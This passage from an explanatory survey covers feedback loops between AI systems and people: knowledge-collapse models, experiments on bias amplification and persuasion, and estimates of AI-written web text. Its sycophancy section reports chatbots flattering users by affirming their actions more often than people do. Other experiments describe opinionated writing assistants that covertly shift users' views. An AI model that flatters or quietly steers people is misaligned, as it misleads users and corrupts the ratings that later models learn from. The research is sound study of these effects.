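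The developer can correct this imbalance by giving the minority more weight in the AI system's training data. But the right weight depends on how separate the groups are and how much each relies on the system, which the developer is unlikely to know exactly. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that if the system updates too quickly, there is no range of training weights that improves on having no AI system in every case they consider. If it updates slowly enough, there is such a range. A fast-updating system may still help in a particular society, but the developer can't rely on it to do so.

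They also found that using several specialised systems, each trained on the beliefs of people with first-hand knowledge of its topic, is always better than using none. Replacing them with a single general system makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate. The specialised systems divide people by what they know rather than by what they prefer to hear, so this result doesn't support chatbots that each serve one political group.

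### When people ask instead of finding out

Economic models of knowledge collapse focus on what people stop learning when an easy answer is available. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, uses the term for a gradual narrowing of the information available to people and a decline in the value they see in looking for alternatives. He argues that language models tend to produce answers near the centre of their training data, and that easy access to these answers can worsen public understanding. The Decoder gives his example of a user who asks what causes inflation and is told "monetary policy". The answer isn't fabricated, but a user who stops there doesn't learn about the other explanations.

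This narrowing can spread through text that people write themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes an article about them. A detector of AI text wouldn't flag the article, because the writer wrote it, even though ChatGPT chose the films. Filtering out machine-written pages therefore can't fully keep the narrowing out of the next model's training data.

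*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) applies Rogers' paradox, an older idea from the study of cultural evolution. Suppose that finding an answer yourself takes effort worth a fifth of the value of a correct answer, and asking a chatbot takes none. Asking is then the better choice as long as the chatbot is right more than 80% of the time. But as more people ask, fewer produce the new knowledge that the next chatbot learns from, and its accuracy falls. The system settles when the chatbot is right 80% of the time. People are then no better off than if they had no chatbot and found everything out themselves.

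Fresh knowledge matters even if models copy perfectly, because facts change. Suppose a tenth of facts change between one model and the next. By Le's equation, if people's new writing supplies 30% of current facts each time, the models' accuracy settles at about 81%. If it supplies only 10%, accuracy settles at about 53%. Le also trained language models on 2,000 fictional facts that changed at a set rate. Accuracy fell and outdated answers became more common when the facts changed faster.

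Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how AI advice affects people's effort to learn. A good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who study their own case also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, but they gain nothing from this contribution. They therefore study less when an AI agent gives them good advice about their case. Decisions improve at first, but general knowledge shrinks, and in this model advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge.

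Whether the stock of general knowledge can disappear entirely depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. When little general knowledge is left, halving the stock reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter of its previous level, and the reward for effort to about 71%. With an elasticity of 4, effort then falls to 0.71^4, or about a quarter, which is just enough to maintain the smaller stock. With a higher elasticity, effort falls below what is needed and the stock shrinks to nothing.

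Even then, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a healthy stock of it if AI accuracy is below a certain level. A society that starts with too little loses it all, and above that accuracy level, every society eventually does. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces the stock, but the stock settles at a positive level in any society that starts with some general knowledge.

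According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, the model implies a temporary moratorium on AI agents so that general knowledge can recover, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. The case for such drastic measures depends heavily on the model's assumptions, including an elasticity above 4. This is high, because a 10% fall in the reward would have to reduce effort by more than a third. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that summaries of the model often omit this condition.

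Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model all have the same preferences and that generations don't overlap. These assumptions matter because a small group who kept studying regardless of the reward would prevent complete collapse. The basic model also assumes that AI systems contribute no general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI-generated data contribute some, general knowledge no longer fell to zero in a collapse. AI systems that make discoveries without human help would weaken the argument further.

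### What could prevent lock-in

Qiu and colleagues mention two forces that could work against lock-in: people's fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire independently of people. In their model, fact-checking would have to reduce users' trust in the AI system as well as give them more independent evidence, because users already take a new measurement in every round and still lock in above the threshold. If the AI system's trust in 100 users stayed at 0.11 but their trust in it fell from 0.11 to 0.09, the gain would drop from 1.21 to 0.99, just below the threshold.

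In Le's model, by contrast, independent evidence is scarce because producing it takes effort. One remedy is for people to ask the chatbot, check its answer, and investigate for themselves if the answer fails. Le cites a 2026 simulation by Collins and colleagues in which this habit made people better off than Rogers' paradox predicts. It works only if checking is reliable and easy enough to keep up.

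Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, propose habits of this kind. They suggest consulting an independent source before acting on a chatbot's advice when the action has real consequences, and asking the chatbot for the strongest counterargument. The counterargument may broaden a person's view, but it isn't independent evidence, because it comes from the same model. A second website or a friend may not be independent either, if the website's author or the friend got the answer from a chatbot.

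Outside checks, such as running code, help much less with moral and political questions like those in the WildChat study, because no test can settle which view is right.

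## Laboratory experiments on people who use, rate and teach AI

Experimenters can measure how AI changes what people think or write by assigning people at random to different AI systems, or to none, and comparing the groups afterwards. Chat logs lack this comparison because they don't record what users would have thought or written without a chatbot. To test a whole loop, experimenters would train a model on people's judgements, let new people use it, and train a second model on the new people's judgements. They would then compare the second model with one trained on judgements from people who had never used the first. Most experiments so far cover only one or two of these steps, and the one that comes closest to a full loop stops before the second model.

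### How a small bias grew

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), each of 50 people first saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and said whether the faces in each group were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. When tested on 300 new groups, half of them sadder, the network answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

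The network exaggerated the bias because the participants' answers were noisy, with only 63% correct. When labels are only weakly related to which faces are sad, a network can reduce its errors by favouring the more common label. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation with artificial labels. When the labels were correct except for 3% switched to "more sad", the network's bias was also 3 percentage points. When the labels were random but 53% of them were "more sad", the network gave that answer every time. This is the same effect as in the photographs of nurses and doctors. Cleaner labels would therefore have prevented most of the amplification.

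Another 50 people first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. The share of "more sad" among their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, rose from 51% in the first 50 of these trials to 61% in the last 50, so the participants had learned the bias and weren't just copying individual answers.

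For comparison, Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the network. Fifty people studied the original participants' answers and then judged new faces. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which isn't significantly different from the original participants' 53%. Their answers had no significant effect on the bias of the next group. Two more groups of 50 received false information about whose answers they were seeing.

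| Source of the answers | Label participants saw | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The label mattered most for whether people switched, while how much bias they learned depended mostly on the real source. In the lock-in model, the gain depends on how much users trust the AI system. In the experiment, labelling answers "AI" was enough to raise that trust, even when the answers came from people.

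The network multiplied the original bias by about 5, and the new participants took on about 40% of the network's bias on average and about 75% by the last 50 trials. Multiplying the two steps gives a rough estimate of the gain, between 2 and 4, so a second network trained only on these participants' answers would probably have been more biased than the first. But if only a tenth of its training data had come from them and the rest from people who had never used the first network, the gain would have been between 0.2 and 0.4. The task also favours amplification, because a half-second look leaves people unsure and makes their answers noisy. The original participants became less biased on their own with practice, answering "more sad" 57% of the time in the first quarter of the trials but only 52% after that.

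People also learned from an accurate AI system. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving from left to right. They did 30 trials with each of three simple algorithms. One always gave the correct percentage, another gave estimates about 25 points too high, and the third made large errors in both directions. With the accurate algorithm, participants' own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone, so they took on less than a tenth of its bias. The erratic algorithm had no significant effect. In longer follow-ups with 50 people each, the accurate algorithm reduced the error by 3.6 points, and the biased one led people to overestimate by about 5 points.

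The participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same. Surveys of whether users think a chatbot has changed their views may therefore miss much of its effect.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Before and after seeing the generated images, participants chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share hardly changed (28% before and 27% after). Participants took the second test soon after seeing the images, and Glickman and Sharot note that nobody yet knows how long such a bias lasts.

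*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* offers some evidence that an AI system's influence can persist after people stop using it. In its experiments, participants classified images in an invented medical diagnosis task with advice from a fictitious, biased AI system, then repeated its errors when they worked without it.

An AI system can also counteract people's existing biases. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose character traits for men and women with the help of AI suggestions. Suggestions that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, while suggestions that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern. So if a developer corrects a model's bias between generations, people's readiness to learn from the model can help weaken the loop.

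### People who know they are training an AI

The influence on people in these experiments was unintended, but people can also deliberately change their behaviour because an AI will learn from it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this with the ultimatum game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so a player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. But people often reject offers they consider unfair.

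In the first experiment, 213 people accepted or rejected offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group. They may have rejected them to get better offers for themselves later, so a second experiment with 335 people added a group whose AI would face only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group.

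Self-interest therefore doesn't explain the result, but the stakes were tiny. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen round at 5% of its value, so rejecting a $3 offer cost a participant at most 15 cents.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, extended this work to five experiments. Participants who had trained an AI still behaved differently when they played again, even after being told that their choices would no longer train one. The researchers interpret this as a new habit. If so, collecting training data can change the people who supply it, even without any output from the resulting model.

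The participants may not have meant to teach the AI anything. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that the researchers didn't ask about motives. Kool suggested that the situation may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports this view. In it, the AI learned how to respond to proposals that the participants or other people would make later. Participants rejected unfair offers, though someone who wanted as much money as possible would have accepted them. Accepting paid immediately and would also have taught the AI to accept low offers later.

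Companies that train on users' data often disclose this in a notice, but few people may read it. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to train an AI but chose not to read how it would use their data. They behaved much like people who didn't know about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. Because the readers chose to read it, they may already have cared more about fairness. In a second experiment, a detailed notice had about the same effect as a brief one.

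A developer who trains on such data therefore gets a mixture of ordinary behaviour and behaviour that people adopted because an AI was learning from them. A model trained as if all of it were ordinary would overestimate how often people reject low offers. That error might make the model fairer, but people with other aims could make a model worse. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within a day.

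### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A writing assistant can affect later training data by adding its words to the text and by changing the writer's mind with its arguments. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

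Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured such tests, each about 24 words long, and could insert them by pressing a key. Afterwards, their attitudes were nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those of people who had written alone.

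A third group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes shifted less, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole effect. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of assisted writers who accepted no suggestions. These writers weren't a random sample, but they probably included many who disagreed with the assistant from the start, which would make a shift towards its position harder to find.

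The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could track how each person changed. The participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas). Those with a biased GPT-4 assistant moved towards its position, while the control group didn't change. Most considered the assistant balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference.

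The failed warnings are a problem for any plan to weaken the loop by telling users about a model's bias. The researchers don't know why the warnings failed. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might work better if they appeared next to the biased suggestions.

The experiments measured attitudes only shortly after the writing, so the shift may fade before it affects anything else the person writes. The researchers also made the assistants take one side, so the results don't show how much influence a commercial assistant with a weaker lean would have. Even if a writer's opinion barely changes, the essay could carry the assistant's lean into a later dataset, because it contains the suggestions the writer accepted.

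### How people rate flattery

Ratings enter training more directly than essays do, because developers collect them as preference data. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how people rate an AI that takes their side in a personal conflict. In one experiment, 804 people imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum whose users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either defended the writer or agreed with the forum.

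In another experiment, 800 people each had an eight-round conversation with GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers instructed a sycophantic version to treat the user's behaviour as justified and another version to treat it as unjustified. The table shows how the sycophantic group's average ratings compared with the other group's.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
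|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's abilities | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The people who liked the sycophantic AI's answers didn't seem to recognise them as flattery. They described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair about as often as the other group described the critical AI that way.

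In the live conversations, some participants may have given the second version of GPT-4o low ratings because its criticism was undeserved. The researchers had instructed it to find fault, and they had chosen conflicts in which the blame was ambiguous. This explanation is less likely for the imagined conflicts, where the critical response matched the forum's verdict and the difference in quality ratings was the same.

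*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. It also found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder reports that the effect on participants was no smaller when the AI used a neutral tone or when the researchers told them the response came from an AI.

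If training rewards highly rated answers, these ratings make the next model more sycophantic, and its users' ratings train the one after that. In the live experiment, participants rated the sycophantic AI's quality 0.46 points higher than the critical AI's on a seven-point scale. The reported margin of error implies that individual ratings typically differed from the average by about 1.4 points. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic AI would be higher than one of the critical AI about 59% of the time. This is close to the 60% in the earlier example of two answer styles, where the preferred style became dominant within ten rounds.

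Real training could be faster or slower than this. Each participant saw only one version of the AI, whereas preference data usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Flattery might be easier to spot in a direct comparison. Developers also combine users' ratings with other signals, such as tests of accuracy. And people may dislike too much flattery, as the complaints about the GPT-4o update suggest. Flattery would then level off at the amount users like best, which could still be more than is good for them.

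Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' ratings, so they didn't test this last part of the loop. They point out that sycophancy can also spread without such training. Users who enjoy flattery say they are more likely to return, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep the flattery. If these users return more often, they will also supply more of the ratings.

### Following a chatbot's advice

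A chatbot can also change what people do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Limbic AI had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The figure was 78% when the chatbot had access to personal information about them and 74% when it didn't. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

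These figures overstate how much the chatbot changed people's behaviour. About 60% of the control group also said they had followed its advice, although they had only talked about hobbies. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some would have done the same things anyway. The trial can't show how many, because it had no group with similar problems who received no advice. On the other hand, the researchers had told everyone to treat the advice with caution, which may have made them less likely to follow it.

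The advice had no lasting benefit for well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. Rewarding a chatbot when people follow its advice could therefore make it more persuasive without making its advice any better. People's ratings of flattery are a poor reward signal for much the same reason.

Someone who changes jobs on a chatbot's advice may later write about the new job. An AI-text detector would miss the chatbot's influence on that writing, as it would with the article about films that ChatGPT had chosen. Luettgau and colleagues didn't track what their participants wrote afterwards, so the size of this effect is unknown.

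## Measurements of AI-written text and its influence on human language

Experiments show that people can pick up an AI system's words and opinions, but they do not measure how often this happens outside the laboratory or how much of the resulting text reaches the web. To find out, researchers have run AI-text detectors on archived web pages and tracked words that chatbots overuse.

### How much of the web AI writes

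Recent estimates of the share of web text that AI has written or edited range from 10% to 50%. The lowest comes from Pew Research Center, which found signs of AI in 10% of the English-language pages in Common Crawl's archive for July 2026. Many of these pages are older than ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Pew found signs of AI in 35% of the pages dated after that release. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they aren't a random sample of the web.

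Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also put the share at 35% for English pages new to the Internet Archive in the first half of 2025. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite counted only articles and classed about half of the new ones as mainly AI-generated. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl and tried to correct for the detectors' errors.

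| Study | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages in the archive, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Pages in that archive dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | up to 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | 24% |
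| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English-only pages | 33% |

Estimates differ largely because some cover new pages and others cover all pages, which also affects the trend. Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share of new pages has stayed near 50% since early 2025, and the agency suspects that publishers lost interest because AI articles do badly in search results. Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the AI-written share of all pages sped up over roughly the same period, from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year.

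If the share of new pages with AI text holds steady, the share across all pages can still rise, but by less each year. Suppose 10% of pages contain AI text, and each year a fifth of the web is replaced by new pages, half of which contain AI text. The overall share then rises to 18%, 24.4% and 29.5%, increases of 8, 6.4 and 5.1 points. A levelling-off among new articles therefore can't explain faster growth overall. AI text may still be spreading on pages that Graphite didn't count, such as product descriptions and small-business websites, or site owners may be using AI to rewrite old pages.

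AI text is much more common in some parts of the web than in others. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites that link to a domain. They found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the lowest-ranked group, which contains 90% of all domains, but on 11.6% of pages in the highest-ranked group, which contains several hundred domains. They also found it on 29.5% of .com pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. A developer who favours highly ranked sites would therefore collect less AI text, though still a substantial amount.

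### Correcting for the detector's errors

A detector flags some human-written pages by mistake and misses some AI-written ones. Let p be the true share of pages with AI text, s the share of those pages that the detector catches, and f the share of human-written pages that it flags. Then

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

The detector that Pew Research Center used flagged 1.09% of .com pages as AI-written in the first half of 2021, before ChatGPT, and 9.35% in the first half of 2026. If all the earlier flags were false alarms, the false-alarm rate has stayed the same, and the detector misses no AI-written pages, the true share of AI-written pages in 2026 is (0.0935 − 0.0109) / (1 − 0.0109), or about 8.4%. About one in nine flagged pages would then be human-written.

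The correction for false alarms matters more where AI text is rare. On .edu pages, the flagged share rose from 0.57% to 1.03%, so false alarms could account for more than half of the recent flags. The 2026 figure for .gov pages, 0.76%, comes from about five flagged pages in a sample of 669.

Visokay and colleagues used the same detector, Open Pangram, and found that it caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text in tests. Using s = 0.72, instead of assuming that the detector misses nothing, raises the share of .com pages from 8.4% to about 11.6%.

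This is still far below the 29.5% that Visokay and colleagues reported for .com pages, so that miss rate can't explain the gap. The two teams also used the detector differently. Visokay and colleagues analysed only each page's main text and excluded pages with very little of it, while Pew's samples had no minimum length. Visokay and colleagues also used a more lenient cut-off, which flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% in Pew's samples. A lenient cut-off catches more lightly edited text but makes the result depend more on the correction for false alarms.

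That correction is less certain than the narrow margin of error around the 24% (22.9% to 24.4%) suggests. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector as an independent check on English text, but it performed barely better than chance on real web pages. For other languages they had only Open Pangram, which detected 36% of the AI text in a test that used output from models from about 2023. If it detects more of the output of current models, the true share of AI text on non-English pages is lower than their estimate of 17%.

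The estimates all show that AI text is common and increasing across the web as a whole, but the amount is uncertain by a factor of two or three. The detectors' false-alarm rate may also have changed since 2021, because they rely on phrasing that is common in chatbot output, and people may have started to write that way too.

### Which feared effects the data support

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common fears about AI text. For each one, they measured a property of the new pages every month from August 2022 to May 2025 and checked whether it rose or fell with the share of AI text. A correlation of 1 would mean the two moved together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

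| Property of new pages | Correlation with AI share | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes |
| Share of factual claims that were false | −0.19 | No |
| Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
| Repetitiveness of the text, as a sign of padding | −0.02 | No |
| Similarity in writing style between pages | 0.24 | No |

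In a survey for the same study, 83% of American adults agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing, making this the most widely held of the six beliefs. The data neither confirmed the belief nor ruled it out. With so few months, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

The test of factual accuracy was especially weak. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, so the test covered at most seven or eight articles per month. The study therefore provides little evidence that AI text is as accurate as human text.

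The two significant results also have other possible explanations. Anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with the AI share too. AI-written pages were more similar to each other in meaning than human-written ones, but people may use AI more for kinds of page, such as marketing, that were already cheerful and alike. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare AI-written and human-written pages of the same kind.

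### AI-favoured words in writing

Researchers can also measure AI's influence without a detector, by tracking changes in vocabulary. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 million biomedical abstracts. The study extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted.

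To estimate how many 2024 abstracts AI had processed, Kobak and colleagues counted those with at least one of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably". The share was 13.4 percentage points higher than predicted. A separate set of 291 rarer words gave almost the same result, 13.6 points. They concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts. The true share is probably higher, since an AI-edited abstract may contain none of these words.

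Vocabulary changes every year, so the same method was applied to earlier years for comparison. There were 190 unusually frequent words in 2021, during the COVID pandemic, and 454 in 2024. Almost all the 2021 words were related to the pandemic, such as "respiratory", whereas almost all the 2024 words were related to style, and two thirds of those style words were verbs. A new research topic is unlikely to explain why scientists in unrelated fields started using words such as "delve" and "underscore".

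News writing shows a smaller shift. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave an OpenAI model the first halves of news sentences and compared its endings with the originals. For each language, he picked the 20 words the model overused most. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more frequent in real news text on average, while words the model and journalists used equally often became 4.5% less frequent. But the AI-favoured words declined in eight of the 34 languages.

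Neither study can distinguish words people wrote themselves from words they pasted from a chatbot, but Kobak and colleagues expect that direct use of AI explains most of the change in abstracts.

### AI-favoured words in speech

Unscripted speech is much less likely than writing to be copied from AI output. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22 million words from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Twenty AI-favoured words became about 23% more frequent on a weighted average. Their synonyms rose by about 3%, which wasn't statistically significant, so a general shift in topics is a less likely explanation. The changes varied a great deal between words, and six of the 20 declined.

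Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they have since extended to April 2026. They transcribed podcasts and used an audio classifier to keep only spontaneous conversation, which left 824,634 episodes. For each AI-favoured word, they built a synthetic control, which is a weighted mixture of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the mixture so that its frequency closely followed that of the AI-favoured word before ChatGPT's release, then used it to estimate how the word's frequency would have changed without ChatGPT.

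In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more frequent than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more frequent relative to their controls. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared on each of 28 earlier dates and found no comparable rise. This makes it unlikely that ChatGPT had simply learned words that were already becoming fashionable.

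They also tested the effect directly on 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that a short conversation can change word choice, but it didn't test whether the change lasts beyond a few minutes.

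Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below its synthetic control, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in a general sample. By then the word had become known as a sign of AI writing, and later OpenAI models used it less. Both developments weakened the feedback loop, and the first required people to notice that AI overused the word. Less noticeable words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", have kept most of their increase in use.

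Chatbots may have acquired these habits from people's ratings. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research on a Llama model that traced the overuse of certain words to training on human feedback. A mild preference among raters could become a strong habit in a chatbot and then a weaker one among its users. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for later models. The mathematical results on fresh human data assumed that it could. But their evidence concerns vocabulary and doesn't show that beliefs spread in the same way.

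### Fewer public questions and answers

Chatbots can also reduce the amount of human text. Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, and these exchanges became training data for language models. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs found in a 2024 paper that activity on the site fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites.

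Activity on Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT, so the study compared it with Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. The remaining posts on Stack Overflow were similar in quality to earlier ones, judging by users' votes, so ChatGPT hadn't replaced only trivial questions.

The effect varies between sites. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen, also in 2024, found a decline on Stack Overflow but none in Reddit communities for programmers. They suggest that people visit Reddit partly for social contact, which a chatbot replaces less easily.

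A programmer who asks a chatbot for help leaves no public record of the problem or its solution. The chatbot's developer may be able to train on the conversation, but nobody else can. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) quotes Dan Klein, a professor at Berkeley, who asks what will fuel future models if people stop creating knowledge independently of them. Tests that run code and knowledge produced by AI systems could replace some of the lost answers, but they would help less with undocumented faults in a particular product, which someone has to encounter first.

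### Between the web and a training set

Developers usually filter web text for quality before training a model on it, but fluent AI text may pass these filters. They also use deduplication, which removes identical or nearly identical pages. Deduplication does little to remove chatbot-written pages that make the same points, because a chatbot words its answer differently each time.

Developers could also remove every page that a detector flags. Suppose 30% of a million English pages contain AI text, and the detector catches 72% of them but also flags 4.5% of human-written pages. The filter removes 216,000 AI pages and 31,500 human ones, and the share of AI text falls from 30% to about 11%. The detector wrongly flags some kinds of human-written page more often. At the cut-off that Visokay and colleagues used, it flagged 28.5% of pages from before 2022 that contained both English and another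 language.

Another approach judges whole collections of documents. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a collection by how varied its vocabulary is, how many rare word sequences it contains, and how much three small language models differ in how predictable they rate its text. AI text should score lower on all three. The method then measures how much the collection differs from a sample of text written before chatbots became common.

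In a very small test with artificial, repetitive text, the combined score tracked the amount of contamination well, but vocabulary alone tracked it slightly better. Removing suspicious documents didn't improve a model trained on the rest, because the contamination hadn't harmed the model. When Myakala and colleagues removed 75% of the collection, they lost useful documents and the model remembered fewer facts. The full method would take months to screen a billion tokens on a single processor core. The method is an early proposal, and nobody has shown that it works on the scale of commercial training data.

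Watermarks would make detection easier. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into two lists before each new token, and the model slightly favours one of them. If the lists are of equal size, about 100 tokens in a 200-token text without a watermark would come from the favoured lists. Fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would have 130 or more by chance, so anyone with the key can recognise a watermarked text that reaches that count.

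A watermark embedded in a text's word choices survives copying, but rewriting the text with another model can remove it. A developer needs a competitor's key to recognise that competitor's text, and people can run open models without any watermark. Dolezal and colleagues describe text watermarks as easy to circumvent and doubt that laws relying on them will be enough.

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on AI-generated content in many cases, and hidden labels in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the file). The metadata disappear when someone copies the text into a web page, and users can delete visible labels.

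The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. The Act also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A news site that reviews its AI-written articles and takes responsibility for them can therefore publish them without a visible label.

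Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish enough detail for outsiders to tell how well any of these measures work. Outsiders don't know which filters the developers use or how often a model trains on each remaining page. The choice of archive snapshots alone could make a large difference. A developer who used only pages collected before 2022 would avoid almost all chatbot text from the web but would have no pages about later events.

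## Case reports from deployed chatbots

Companies rarely publish details of their training, but they sometimes explain a fault after users have noticed it. OpenAI has done this for two faults in ChatGPT, and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has done it for one in its chatbot Grok. These cases happened in products with real users, unlike the blackmail tests.

### ChatGPT's goblins

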